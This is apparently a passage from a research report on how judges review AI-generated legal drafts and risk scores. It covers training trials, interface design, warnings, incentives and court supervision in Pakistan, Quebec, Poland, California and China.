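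Sorting prompts by what the judge asked for also misses delegation that happens afterwards. A judge may ask a harmless question about the law and then build a ruling on the answer without checking it. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award for this kind of reliance. The arbitrator had based his reasoning on sources invented by AI, and the court held that he had thereby "delegated part of his decision-making power". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the court added that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part in it.

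### What a course could teach

A course can give judges at least four things: knowledge of a tool's typical errors, a habit of checking sources, practice at finding errors, and awareness of their own bias. The evidence from courts is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The best evidence on training concerns judges' knowledge of typical AI errors. In a randomised trial, the Pakistani judges learned that asking AI open legal questions was risky and then asked fewer of them. This shows that they avoided a risky use, but not that they could recognise a wrong answer.

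Knowledge of an AI tool's weaknesses can also go out of date. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 22 judges in Quebec tried nine specialised AI assistants, with weekly meetings that covered invented answers and bias. The Superior Court of Québec tested the assistants with 90 questions. Those for writing and translation scored 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10, while those for legal research scored 7.8 to 9.0, with the most uneven results on the Criminal Code. A judge who knows this can check answers on criminal law more carefully. But halfway through the project, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test them all again.

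Both programmes also taught judges to check sources, but neither measured whether they did so. Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges to verify the references JudgeGPT supplied, and the Quebec pilot required judges to verify everything. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026), 89% of the judges who answered its final survey found the assistants' limitations understandable and manageable. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. These answers are weak evidence that judges reviewed the output well, because a judge with automation bias would probably answer the same way. The Quebec court had planned a control group but dropped it because the judges needed so much support.

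A fixed routine may be more dependable than a lesson judges have to remember. Masuhara asks lawyers to provide the full text of every decision they rely on, because producing the whole text of a decision that doesn't exist is much harder than producing a name and citation. Wingate applies the same idea to drafts from his own staff with his printouts.

Neither programme appears to have given judges drafts with planted errors and then shown them which ones they missed. Judges rarely get this feedback in ordinary work, since a judge who overlooks a false quotation may never hear about it. The Pakistani judges saw examples of bad answers and practised verification, but seeing an error someone has pointed out is easier than finding one in a fluent draft.

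Making judges aware of their own automation bias is also largely untested. Lessons on AI bias usually cover bias in the model, such as treating men and women differently, rather than in the judge. The Pakistani training was meant to discourage uncritical reliance, but the trial did not measure how readily judges accepted wrong answers. Like a general warning to be sceptical, awareness of automation bias could also lead judges to reject more good drafts along with the bad ones.

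### Why a draft needs different checks

A judge can check the facts behind a nine-factor risk score by comparing nine entries with the record. But a draft ruling written by generative AI may contain dozens of statements, which can be wrong in different ways. Most of the examples below come from the withdrawn American rulings.

| Error in a draft | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
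| Invented case | Alleged in the Quebec fraud judgment | Search a case-law database |
| Invented quotation | The Neals decision | Open the cited case and search for the words |
| Misstated outcome of a case | The Neals decision | Read the cited case |
| People unconnected to the case | The Wingate opinion | Compare the names with the court's file |
| Omitted argument | A tenant's claim that the landlord sued too late | Read what the parties submitted |

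A reviewer can find every kind of error except an omitted argument by checking what the draft contains. The time this takes depends mainly on the length of the draft and the cases it cites. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the case file, which may be far longer. A judge who has learned to check every citation may therefore become very good at catching invented cases without getting better at noticing missing arguments. Checking citations might even give the judge false confidence, because a draft with ten correct citations looks thorough.

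JudgeGPT's footnotes have the same weakness. They help a judge check the passages the software found, but not those it missed. Because the search relies on keywords, a question about "eviction" could miss an important precedent that uses the word "ejectment". The judge could open all ten passages, find them accurate and never learn that the precedent exists.

This also makes one of the trial's encouraging results less clear. Trained judges did more summarising with AI, which the course had presented as a low-risk use. A model probably fabricates less when summarising a document it has been given than when answering an open question, but its summary can still leave out a decisive argument.

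To train judges to notice omissions, an instructor could give them a file and a summary that leaves out one important argument, ask what is missing, and then show them the answer. This would at least teach judges how often they miss omissions and which kinds of documents they need to read in full.

### Whether the results would hold elsewhere

The trial took place only in Pakistan, where courts are unusually overworked. Mehmood and colleagues report that Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Pakistani trial judges also have little help with research and drafting. An AI tool may save them more time than it would save a judge with several clerks, but they may also be under more pressure to accept its output.

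The participants volunteered, and the organisers offered certificates and invited the top 1% to a symposium in Zurich. Judges ordered to attend a course might learn less from it. The researchers also helped build the tool they evaluated, although they declare no financial interest in it.

JudgeGPT's GPT-4 models are several generations behind those now available. Newer models may produce fewer fictitious cases, which would make the lesson about false citations less useful and the remaining errors harder to find.

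The effects of the course could fade too. Judges used JudgeGPT most in the period soon after they received it and less after that, though they did not stop. Nobody measured whether they kept checking its sources, and the survey three months after the course covered their attitudes and use but not their ability to find errors.

### Testing oversight instead of use

The cheapest follow-up study would check every citation in the roughly 4,000 rulings that judges have already submitted, and compare how often the three groups cited cases that don't exist or misquoted real ones. If trained judges used AI more but made no more of these errors per ruling, that would be some evidence that they checked their sources. The comparison might still overstate how carefully they usually check, because judges who know that a teacher will read a ruling may submit a careful one. It would also not detect omitted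 arguments.

A better test would use AI drafts of rulings in closed cases. Researchers would plant invented citations, misstated precedents and omitted arguments in some drafts and leave others sound. They would randomly assign judges to no training, a course like the Pakistani one, or the same course plus practice at finding planted errors, with feedback. Every judge would have the full case file and a realistic time limit. The researchers would count the errors judges corrected and the sound passages they made worse, and report the results by type of error.

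The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 384 faulty drafts in each group if every review were independent. But a careful judge tends to be careful with every draft, so several reviews by one judge provide less information than the same number by different judges. With four faulty drafts per judge and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one judge's reviews, each group would need about 154 judges. The two smaller groups in Pakistan had 180 and 182 judges.

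If trained judges corrected more errors without wrongly changing more correct passages, the course would have improved oversight. If they rejected more passages whether or not these contained errors, it would only have made them more suspicious. If they detected errors at the same rate but sent more prompts and finished more cases, the course would have increased the use of AI without improving its supervision. The researchers should test the same judges again a year later, using drafts from the court's current model at that time, to find out whether any improvement lasts and extends to new kinds of error.

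## How the interface and the order of work affect review

The effect of training depends on what judges remember months later, whereas they see the tool's screen in every case. Its designers decide whether the tool's answer appears before or after judges give their own, what information appears with it and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but mostly on lay people and students or in medical settings, and rarely on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps in research on how judges' responses to AI advice vary with their working environment.

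### Deciding before or after seeing the output

Public-sector tools typically show their assessment first and then ask an official to confirm or change it. The assessment can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that users of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. A judge who has to record a view before seeing the assessment must at least read the evidence without that starting point.

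Agudo and colleagues tested how the order of work affects simulated judgments of guilt. In their first experiment, 150 lay people from Spain each judged three defendants after reading seven witness statements that all supported the same verdict. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly for the first two defendants and wrongly for the third. About half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the wrong rating first.

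That gap shows how badly a wrong output can distort a judgment, but the people who judged first then saw the AI's rating too, and could confirm or change their own answer. Of these 74 people, 49 were right before they saw the rating. Afterwards, 32 were right, 10 accepted the AI's rating, and 32 chose "medium", the only other option. A judge who chose the middle option in the same way might award half of a claim that deserved to fail.

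When both groups could see the AI's wrong rating, 43.2% of those who had judged the case before seeing it were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, had a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, and 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three right when they could see its rating, compared with 29.5% of the others.

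Newer work points in the same direction. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge would have awarded €6,000 but settles on €8,000 after seeing a draft that awards €10,000, the judge has given the draft a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants made their own estimates and also worked with an AI system's figures. They gave the AI's figures an average weight of 0.51, and the figures influenced them more under time pressure.

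If a judge and an AI tool are equally accurate and err independently, a figure halfway between theirs will usually be closer to the truth than either one. But the participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved towards the AI's figure whether this improved their estimate or made it worse.

None of these experiments tested judges. Agudo and colleagues justified using lay people by citing earlier research in which professionals behaved similarly, but judges have more practice at resisting bad arguments than people recruited online. For now, the better reason to make judges decide before seeing the draft is that a note of their provisional view lets an appeal court or an auditor see how much the draft changed it.

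### Explanations and confidence figures

Language models usually explain their answers, and they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A reader who cannot easily check the answer may treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is correct. The EDPS reports a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

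In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 instances, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then opened the sources and corrected it.

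One study's main experiment gave each participant eight questions with answers from a fictitious model, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

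The difference probably depends on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A judge can check "The landlord accepted the keys on 3 May (file, page 14)" in seconds by opening page 14. To check "The tenant's account is more credible overall", the judge would have to read both accounts and might as well decide the point unaided.

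A judge can use confidence figures to decide which outputs to spend time on, but this helps only if the outputs with low figures are the weaker ones. The EDPS recommends that decision-support systems provide such figures. In one recent laboratory study cited in *PaperTrail*, highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. In another, marking uncertainty word by word made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often slowed them down and did not reliably help them tell when to rely on the model.

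A court can check whether dates and citations given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. It is harder to check a figure such as "90% confident that the claim should succeed". Highlighting also cannot reveal an argument that a summary leaves out.

### Warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings in *Loomis*. Such warnings are meant to make judges look harder at a tool's advice by telling them that it can be wrong. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) later tested warnings of this kind on 878 Americans with jury experience, who assessed defendants from fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of German legal research institutes, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence. They did not change participants'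 bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

The researchers then tried to make the warnings work. Plain language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference. Feedback and rewards for correct answers had a small effect that was clear only when the researchers added strong graphical warnings. Participants then followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings did not help them tell good advice from bad.

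A newer and more encouraging study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same colour mix. Some students first read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

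The uninformed students followed the bad advice more and more as the task went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed cautious. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant by the second half of the assisted task. The students who had read "80% correct" fell in between but did not differ significantly from either group, so the experiment does not show that the negative wording works better. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in a second experiment. In a third, students who received a warning and AI advice still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

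The two studies differ in whether people could check the recommendation. The students could see for themselves which colour was more common, but a defendant's file doesn't show whether that person will reoffend. A warning is meant to make people check, so it should help most when they have something to check against. On this reasoning, a warning above a draft ruling, such as "2 of the last 100 drafts misquoted a precedent", would be more useful than a similar warning above a risk score. Neither study included judges.

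### Forced pauses

Some designs make people think before they can accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such "cognitive forcing functions" on a task in which people replaced the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. The designs made people decide before seeing the recommendation, slowed the process down, or showed the recommendation only on request. They reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

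Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, a task closer to a court's work than planning meals. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop responding to prompts because they see so many. A 30-second delay before a judge can click "accept" could also fail in a busy court, since the judge can spend the 30 seconds on another case.

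Asking people to argue against themselves gives the pause a purpose, but it may not improve their judgment. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on police investigations that involved no AI, 293 participants judged an innocent suspect's guilt no more accurately when they were told to try to disprove their beliefs, to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, or to do both. The instructions may have been too brief to change an established habit, and a checkbox marked "I have considered the opposite view" is even briefer.

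An interface can also lead people to decide before they are ready. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw AI advice were less likely to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. Paying for accuracy made them withhold judgment more often, but still less often than people without advice. A judge must eventually decide the case but can first order a missing document or ask the parties a question, and a screen that offers only "accept" and "change" hides those options.

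### Reasons for departing from the output

When users must give reasons only for overriding an output, as with RisCanvi, agreement becomes the easier path. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let q be the judge's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, B the value the judge places on a right result over a wrong one, and c the extra work of overriding, measured on the same scale. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding is worth the trouble when:

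qB − (1 − q)B > c, or equivalently q > ½ + c / 2B

If overriding adds no extra burden, the judge overrides whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If the extra burden equals 0.4 times B, the judge overrides only when more than 70% sure that the output is wrong. A judge who thinks a score is 60% likely to be wrong will then follow it anyway, and the log will record an ordinary agreement.

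Requiring a short reason in every case makes agreeing with the tool take as much effort as disagreeing, though judges may then paste the same sentence each time. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the judge agreed, would take less time. Asking for the reason before the output appears would prevent judges from simply copying the tool's explanation. RisCanvi, by contrast, requires a second person to approve any change to a rating, according to Agudo and colleagues. This guards against careless overrides but makes disagreeing with the tool take even more effort.

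### Watching, acting once and asking questions

All of these design choices help only if the reviewer can act usefully on a doubt, which depends on where the reviewer enters the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a theoretical computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the human is the outside source. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to stop the machine does not count.

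In "trivial monitoring", the machine requests no real input from the human, who can only let it finish or stop it. In an "endpoint action", it requests input exactly once, at the end, and the human's answer is the result. In an "involved interaction", it requests input more than once, with no limit fixed in advance. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three setups with a route planner. The driver can, respectively, take or refuse the one route on offer, choose from a list of routes, or say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer questions, after which the software might suggest the train.

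The table applies the three arrangements to a small-claims court.

| The reviewer | Example | Can correct | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | A clerk can stop automatic payment orders before they go out | An obviously wrong order, by blocking it | The order's content, because the clerk cannot write a new one |
| Acts once at the end | A judge receives a finished draft and writes the ruling | Any error the judge notices in the draft | Earlier choices, such as which documents the software skipped, unless the judge returns to the file |
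| Can ask questions throughout | A judge tells the software that a letter arrived late and asks what follows | Wrong assumptions, before the rest of the draft depends on them | Errors that neither notices, or that the software talks the judge into |

A bail judge who sees a score and then decides acts only once, at the end. Adding a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes does not let the judge and the software respond to each other. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed list of questions is mathematically close to one big question at the end, here a choice among 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. People find 20 boxes far easier than a million options, but the software still never responds to a doubt that the form does not cover.

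People who watch a system tend to get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to stop it. Someone who acts only once tends to depend heavily on what the screen shows at that moment. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that did not specify where the fire was. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. Similarly, if a court tool reports "inconsistency found" without a page number, the judge does not know where to look.

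Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the human can catch problems before they reach the final output. But they also think that the more often human and machine exchange work, the harder it is to establish who was responsible for a mistake, for example in a ruling produced over forty exchanges.

Their argument is theoretical, but recent experiments show another danger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with language models that the researchers had instructed to be always right, always wrong, or right half the time. Conversation with the models persuaded people substantially more than fixed hints did, and more than conversation with other humans. When participants received no feedback on their answers, the assistants that were always wrong were as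 persuasive as those that were always right.

Judges rarely get feedback on their rulings, so being able to question the software gives them more power to correct it but also exposes them to more arguments that could persuade them. One way to keep the benefit is to ask about the contents of the case file. A judge can check the answer to "Where does the tenant mention the boiler?", whereas "Are you sure the tenant should lose?" invites another fluent argument. In Kim and colleagues' study of 16 people, follow-up questions alone rarely changed participants' answers, which stayed the same in 44 of 47 instances.

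### Letting the machine check the human

A court can also reverse the roles by having a person do the work and software check it for mistakes. Agudo and colleagues recommend this, with another person or a committee to settle disagreements, after finding that a wrong rating made judgments worse. The software's failures do less harm in this arrangement. If it misses an error in a judge's draft, the ruling is the same as it would have been without the tool, provided the judge took as much care as before, whereas an error that a judge misses in a machine's draft goes into the ruling.

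Default judgments show why courts might want such checks. A court issues one when the defendant does not respond to a claim, so no opposing party points out defects in the claim. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in such cases each year, and court attorneys have a few minutes to check each one against roughly a dozen legal requirements.

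*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) reports an audit of 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. The researchers found that 37 contained errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment, 4 should have led to a smaller award, and 4 should not have ended in a default judgment, for example because the creditor had sued too late. In a separate sample of 100 requests, 6 had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, and the court had rejected none of them for failing the requirements the researchers checked.

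The team, based mainly at Stanford University, then built a "Default Assistant" with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the software first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file and confirms that they appear there. It then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. This order prevents the software from citing nonexistent passages, but the software can still miss relevant ones.

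In the test, 66 law students took an 80-minute course and reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and others without it. Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 93% per requirement, or by 4.9 percentage points, and review took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages:

- On the last payment date and the time limit for suing, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Students found more of the defects (97% instead of 91%) and raised fewer false objections.
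- On the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, accuracy rose from 86% to 94%, but the share of defects found fell from 82% to 76%.
- On the debtor's address, accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, but the share of defects found fell from 75% to 67%.

Each of the two falls is at most two cases, so they may be due to chance. They could also be early signs of automation bias, with students accepting a "satisfied" that they would otherwise have questioned. Overall accuracy can hide such a loss because most files have no defect, so a reviewer can improve it by raising fewer false objections.

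Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on four of the seven requirements, equally accurate on two and less accurate on one. The margins are small, but the result is close to what Gaube and colleagues call "synergy". Quotations that the students could check may have helped them disagree with the software when it was wrong.

The result may not apply to court staff. The students were new to the work but had ten minutes per case, whereas staff may have as little as four. When time ran out, the website marked unfinished items as satisfied, so some of the gain may have come from assisted students getting through more of the list. Four hours is also too short for learned carelessness to develop. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the tool permanently.

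The Default Assistant only partly reverses the roles. It checks the creditor's papers, but it shows its recommendations while the reviewer is still deciding, so they can anchor the reviewer's judgment. In a full reversal, staff would complete their own checklist first, and the software would then show only where its results differ from theirs. The study did not compare the two approaches.

A full reversal would produce false alarms. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 draft rulings omit an important argument. The software flags 40 of these, along with 95 of the 950 sound drafts, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right. This is tolerable if judges can dismiss each false flag in a minute, but harmful if they retreat from sound decisions when the software disagrees, as Agudo's participants did. A flag should therefore point to a page and leave the conclusion to the judge.

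### A screen for a small-claims decision

A tenant sues for the return of a €1,200 deposit, and the landlord says that the tenant burned a worktop that cost €900 to replace. A court that took the evidence seriously might design the judge's screen like this:

1. The judge sees the claim, the defence and the documents, without any AI output, and hears the parties.
2. The judge enters a provisional result, a sum and a sentence of reasons, or chooses "undecided" and notes what is missing. Here the judge enters €300, because the tenant burned the worktop.
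3. The software compares this entry with the file and shows up to five passages that the reasons do not address. It proposes no result or sum. One passage is from the inventory the landlord signed when the tenant moved in: "burn mark beside hob", page 6.
4. For each passage, the judge chooses "changes my view", "does not change my view" or "not relevant", and writes one line whichever it is. The judge opens page 6 and changes the award to €1,200.
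5. The judge writes the ruling, and the software checks its dates, sums and citations.

A line at the top of the third screen gives the result of the court's latest test, such as "This tool missed 12 of 100 relevant passages." It appears there because the judge might assume at that point that the list is complete.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination on judges, and several parts of it are guesses. Judges may treat the provisional entry as a formality and type the first figure that comes to mind. Or they may defend the €300 they have committed to and dismiss the inventory, which would still be selective adherence. Asking judges for notes on the evidence instead of a result might avoid this, but it would leave a poorer record of what the software changed.

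The limit of five passages is arbitrary. A lower limit would hide some real omissions, and a higher one would bring back alert fatigue. Withholding the proposed sum should reduce anchoring, but the choice of passages can still steer the judge, for instance if four of the five favour the landlord. The "undecided" button might lead to better evidence or just to more adjournments. The one-line reasons make agreeing and disagreeing equally laborious, but in a simple case the procedure could take longer than deciding without software.

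## What time, incentives and judicial independence allow

A well-designed interface is of little use to a judge who has four minutes per case or expects a reprimand for disagreeing with the software. Courts, rather than individual judges, usually control the caseload, the instructions and the consequences. In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS therefore makes organisations responsible for allowing enough time for each review, giving reviewers real authority and clear procedures, and making sure that nobody suffers for overriding the system.

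### The time budget

Suppose a judge needs 60 minutes to write a routine ruling. With a drafting tool, the judge can produce and edit a text in 15 minutes, but checking it properly against the file takes another 30. The tool therefore saves 15 minutes instead of the 45 that the court may have expected when it bought the tool.

The number of rulings the court expects determines whether the checking happens. For a judge who spends six hours a day on rulings:

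minutes left for checking each draft = 360 / (rulings per day) − 15

| Rulings expected per day | Minutes left for checking each draft |
|---|---|
| 6 (as before the tool) | 45 |
| 8 | 30 |
| 12 | 15 |
| 24 | 0 |

At 8 rulings a day, the judge can check every draft and still finish two more cases than before. At 12, the judge has half the time needed for a proper check. A court that expects 24 uses all the time saved to decide more cases and leaves none for review, even if its rules still require it.

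Real courts rarely publish the figures needed to place them in this table. Shenzhen's judges handled about 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, so if their working hours stayed the same, they spent about a third less time on each case. They may have saved all of that time on typing, or some of it on reading.

An AI tool can still save some time after its output is checked, as it did for the law students who tested the Default Assistant, but Quebec's courts warn that checking may use up all the time a tool saves.

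The EDPS notes that the time needed depends on the type of decision. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. A judge can confirm a date in seconds, but may need an hour to check whether a summary is fair. A flat time allowance per AI review would suit neither task. A court could set better allowances by testing judges on closed cases with planted errors under different time limits, and noting when extra minutes stop improving the results.

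### An override button that almost nobody used

The Polish system that sorted job seekers into three profiles shows how far an organisation can discourage overrides without forbidding them. About a third of job seekers received the third profile, which excluded them from most kinds of support. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that nearly half of the advisers (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, but that advisers changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

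The two sociologists attribute this reluctance partly to the procedure. Advisers could accept a profile without justification, but to change one they had to write a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

In any case, advisers had little time to question a profile. In 2014 each had an average of 234 clients. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes that December. In 2015 most took no more than four minutes, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the adviser had to ask. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the figure of 0.58% does not by itself prove that advisers missed errors. But it would be surprising if such short interviews had produced so few profiles that needed changing.

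The advisers still used their judgment, but the software did not record it. The questionnaire listed 22 obstacles to finding work but not homelessness, so some advisers ticked the nearest alternative, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that homeless people were placed in the third profile regardless of the automatic score. The log would then record that the adviser agreed with the software, even though the adviser had steered the result. Court staff who fill in a risk questionnaire could do the same, and a record of overrides would not reveal it.

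Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found on procedural grounds that the system violated data protection standards, and a later government then withdrew it (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

### Blame for the wrong override

Extra work is only one cost of disagreeing. The EDPS notes that reviewers may follow a system because they fear what will happen if they override it and it turns out to have been right. With q again as the judge's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong and B as the value of a right result over a wrong one, let K be the extra blame for a mistaken override. Leaving aside the extra work, overriding is worthwhile for the judge when:

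qB > (1 − q)(B + K), or equivalently q > (B + K) / (2B + K)

If the extra blame is as large as B, the judge must be more than 67% sure, rather than 50%, that the output is wrong before overriding it. If the extra blame is three times B, the judge must be more than 80% sure. A bail judge in that position may follow a "high" score that is probably wrong.

In the opinion article *AI and Judicial Independence*, Popotas (2026) warns that making judges liable for their use of AI could push them towards the tool's recommendation. This depends on which errors they are liable for. A judge who is liable only for mistaken overrides will override less, but one who is equally liable for following a bad output has no such reason to conform.

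The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the causes of a failure before blaming the person operating the system. For example, a court that discovers a false quotation in a ruling should ask how many drafts the judge had to approve that day, as well as why the judge missed it.

### What 1,411 professionals did with a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether human reviewers prevent discrimination by AI, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained two kinds of model to predict performance. The "generic" AI used gender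 and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to get advice from the fair AI, 477 to get advice from the generic AI, and 460 to get none. They told those who got advice which kind of AI it came from and what that meant for discrimination. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

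Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those without AI advice tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their decisions as much as they did without AI, so their biases did not cancel out the AI's.

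However, the participants often went against the AI's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. A reviewer can therefore ignore most of a tool's useful advice and still be influenced by its bias.

The participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The two groups also did not differ in how fair they thought their AI was. A court that asks its judges whether AI influences them should give their answers little weight.

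The study is also often cited for finding that reviewers put their employer's interests above fairness. This finding comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment, in which participants had no employer to please. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination. They saw it as their job to represent the company's view, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

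Thirteen interviews can suggest why people defer to an employer, but they are too few to show how common this is. A simpler explanation for the experiment's results is that participants earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair.

### Which of these pressures reach judges

Judges' independence should make them less likely than bank employees to defer to an AI score. A judge who thinks a score is discriminatory also has a legal duty to say so, whereas the interviewees mostly had a company policy to follow.

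But a court also has its own interests, mainly clearing its backlog. The pressure to do so is harder to resist than a bank's interest in profit because it serves a good cause. Litigants suffer when they wait, so a judge who approves drafts quickly may believe this helps them. If the court counts finished cases but not the errors in them, it rewards the same behaviour as Robodebt's targets did.

The prospect of promotion can have a similar effect. In China, a judge's evaluation takes into account how often higher courts amend or reverse their rulings, according to *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025). This gives judges a strong reason to follow earlier decisions, and a reason to follow the software if the higher court is known to consult it too. Where judges must win elections, voters are more likely to punish them for a release that ends in a crime than for a needless detention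 that nobody can identify.

Popotas lists two more ways governments could pressure judges: tying their pay to performance, and cutting court budgets once AI is in place. With a budget cut, the arithmetic of the 24 rulings applies to a whole country. If a ministry removes a third of the posts because the tools are supposed to save a third of the work, judges lose the time to check the tools' output, even though their formal independence is unchanged.

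### The same log can measure review or punish it

A court needs records to find out whether judges review AI output effectively. A useful log would contain the output, the judge's provisional view, the final decision and the time between them. A court president could also use this log to see which judges disagree with the software most often.

China is the clearest case of courts using such information to supervise judges. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe software that compares a draft judgment with earlier rulings and internal guidelines. If the draft deviates, the software raises an alert, and the judge must justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going ahead. Judges must also search for "similar cases" before they rule, and the court's own authorities often define what counts as similar. One provincial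 high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines two supervision platforms, one built by the high court of Jiangxi province and the other by a court in the city of Yibin. Official reports present both as models for other courts. The platforms support "trial supervision and management", through which senior judges monitor cases and intervene in sensitive ones. Papagianneas argues that automation lets court leaders find sensitive cases more systematically while routine cases follow the ordinary legal rules. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, the official account of the Yibin platform acknowledges that many judges had been resisting supervision.

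Chinese policy still holds judges responsible for rulings. The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 guidelines require judges to make all rulings but allow AI results to serve as references in judicial supervision and management, according to China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025*. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as reported in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*. A judge can thus be solely responsible for a ruling and still have to explain to a superior why it differs from the software's suggestion. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, an Oxford inventory, reports that training in these tools is neither mandatory nor systematic.

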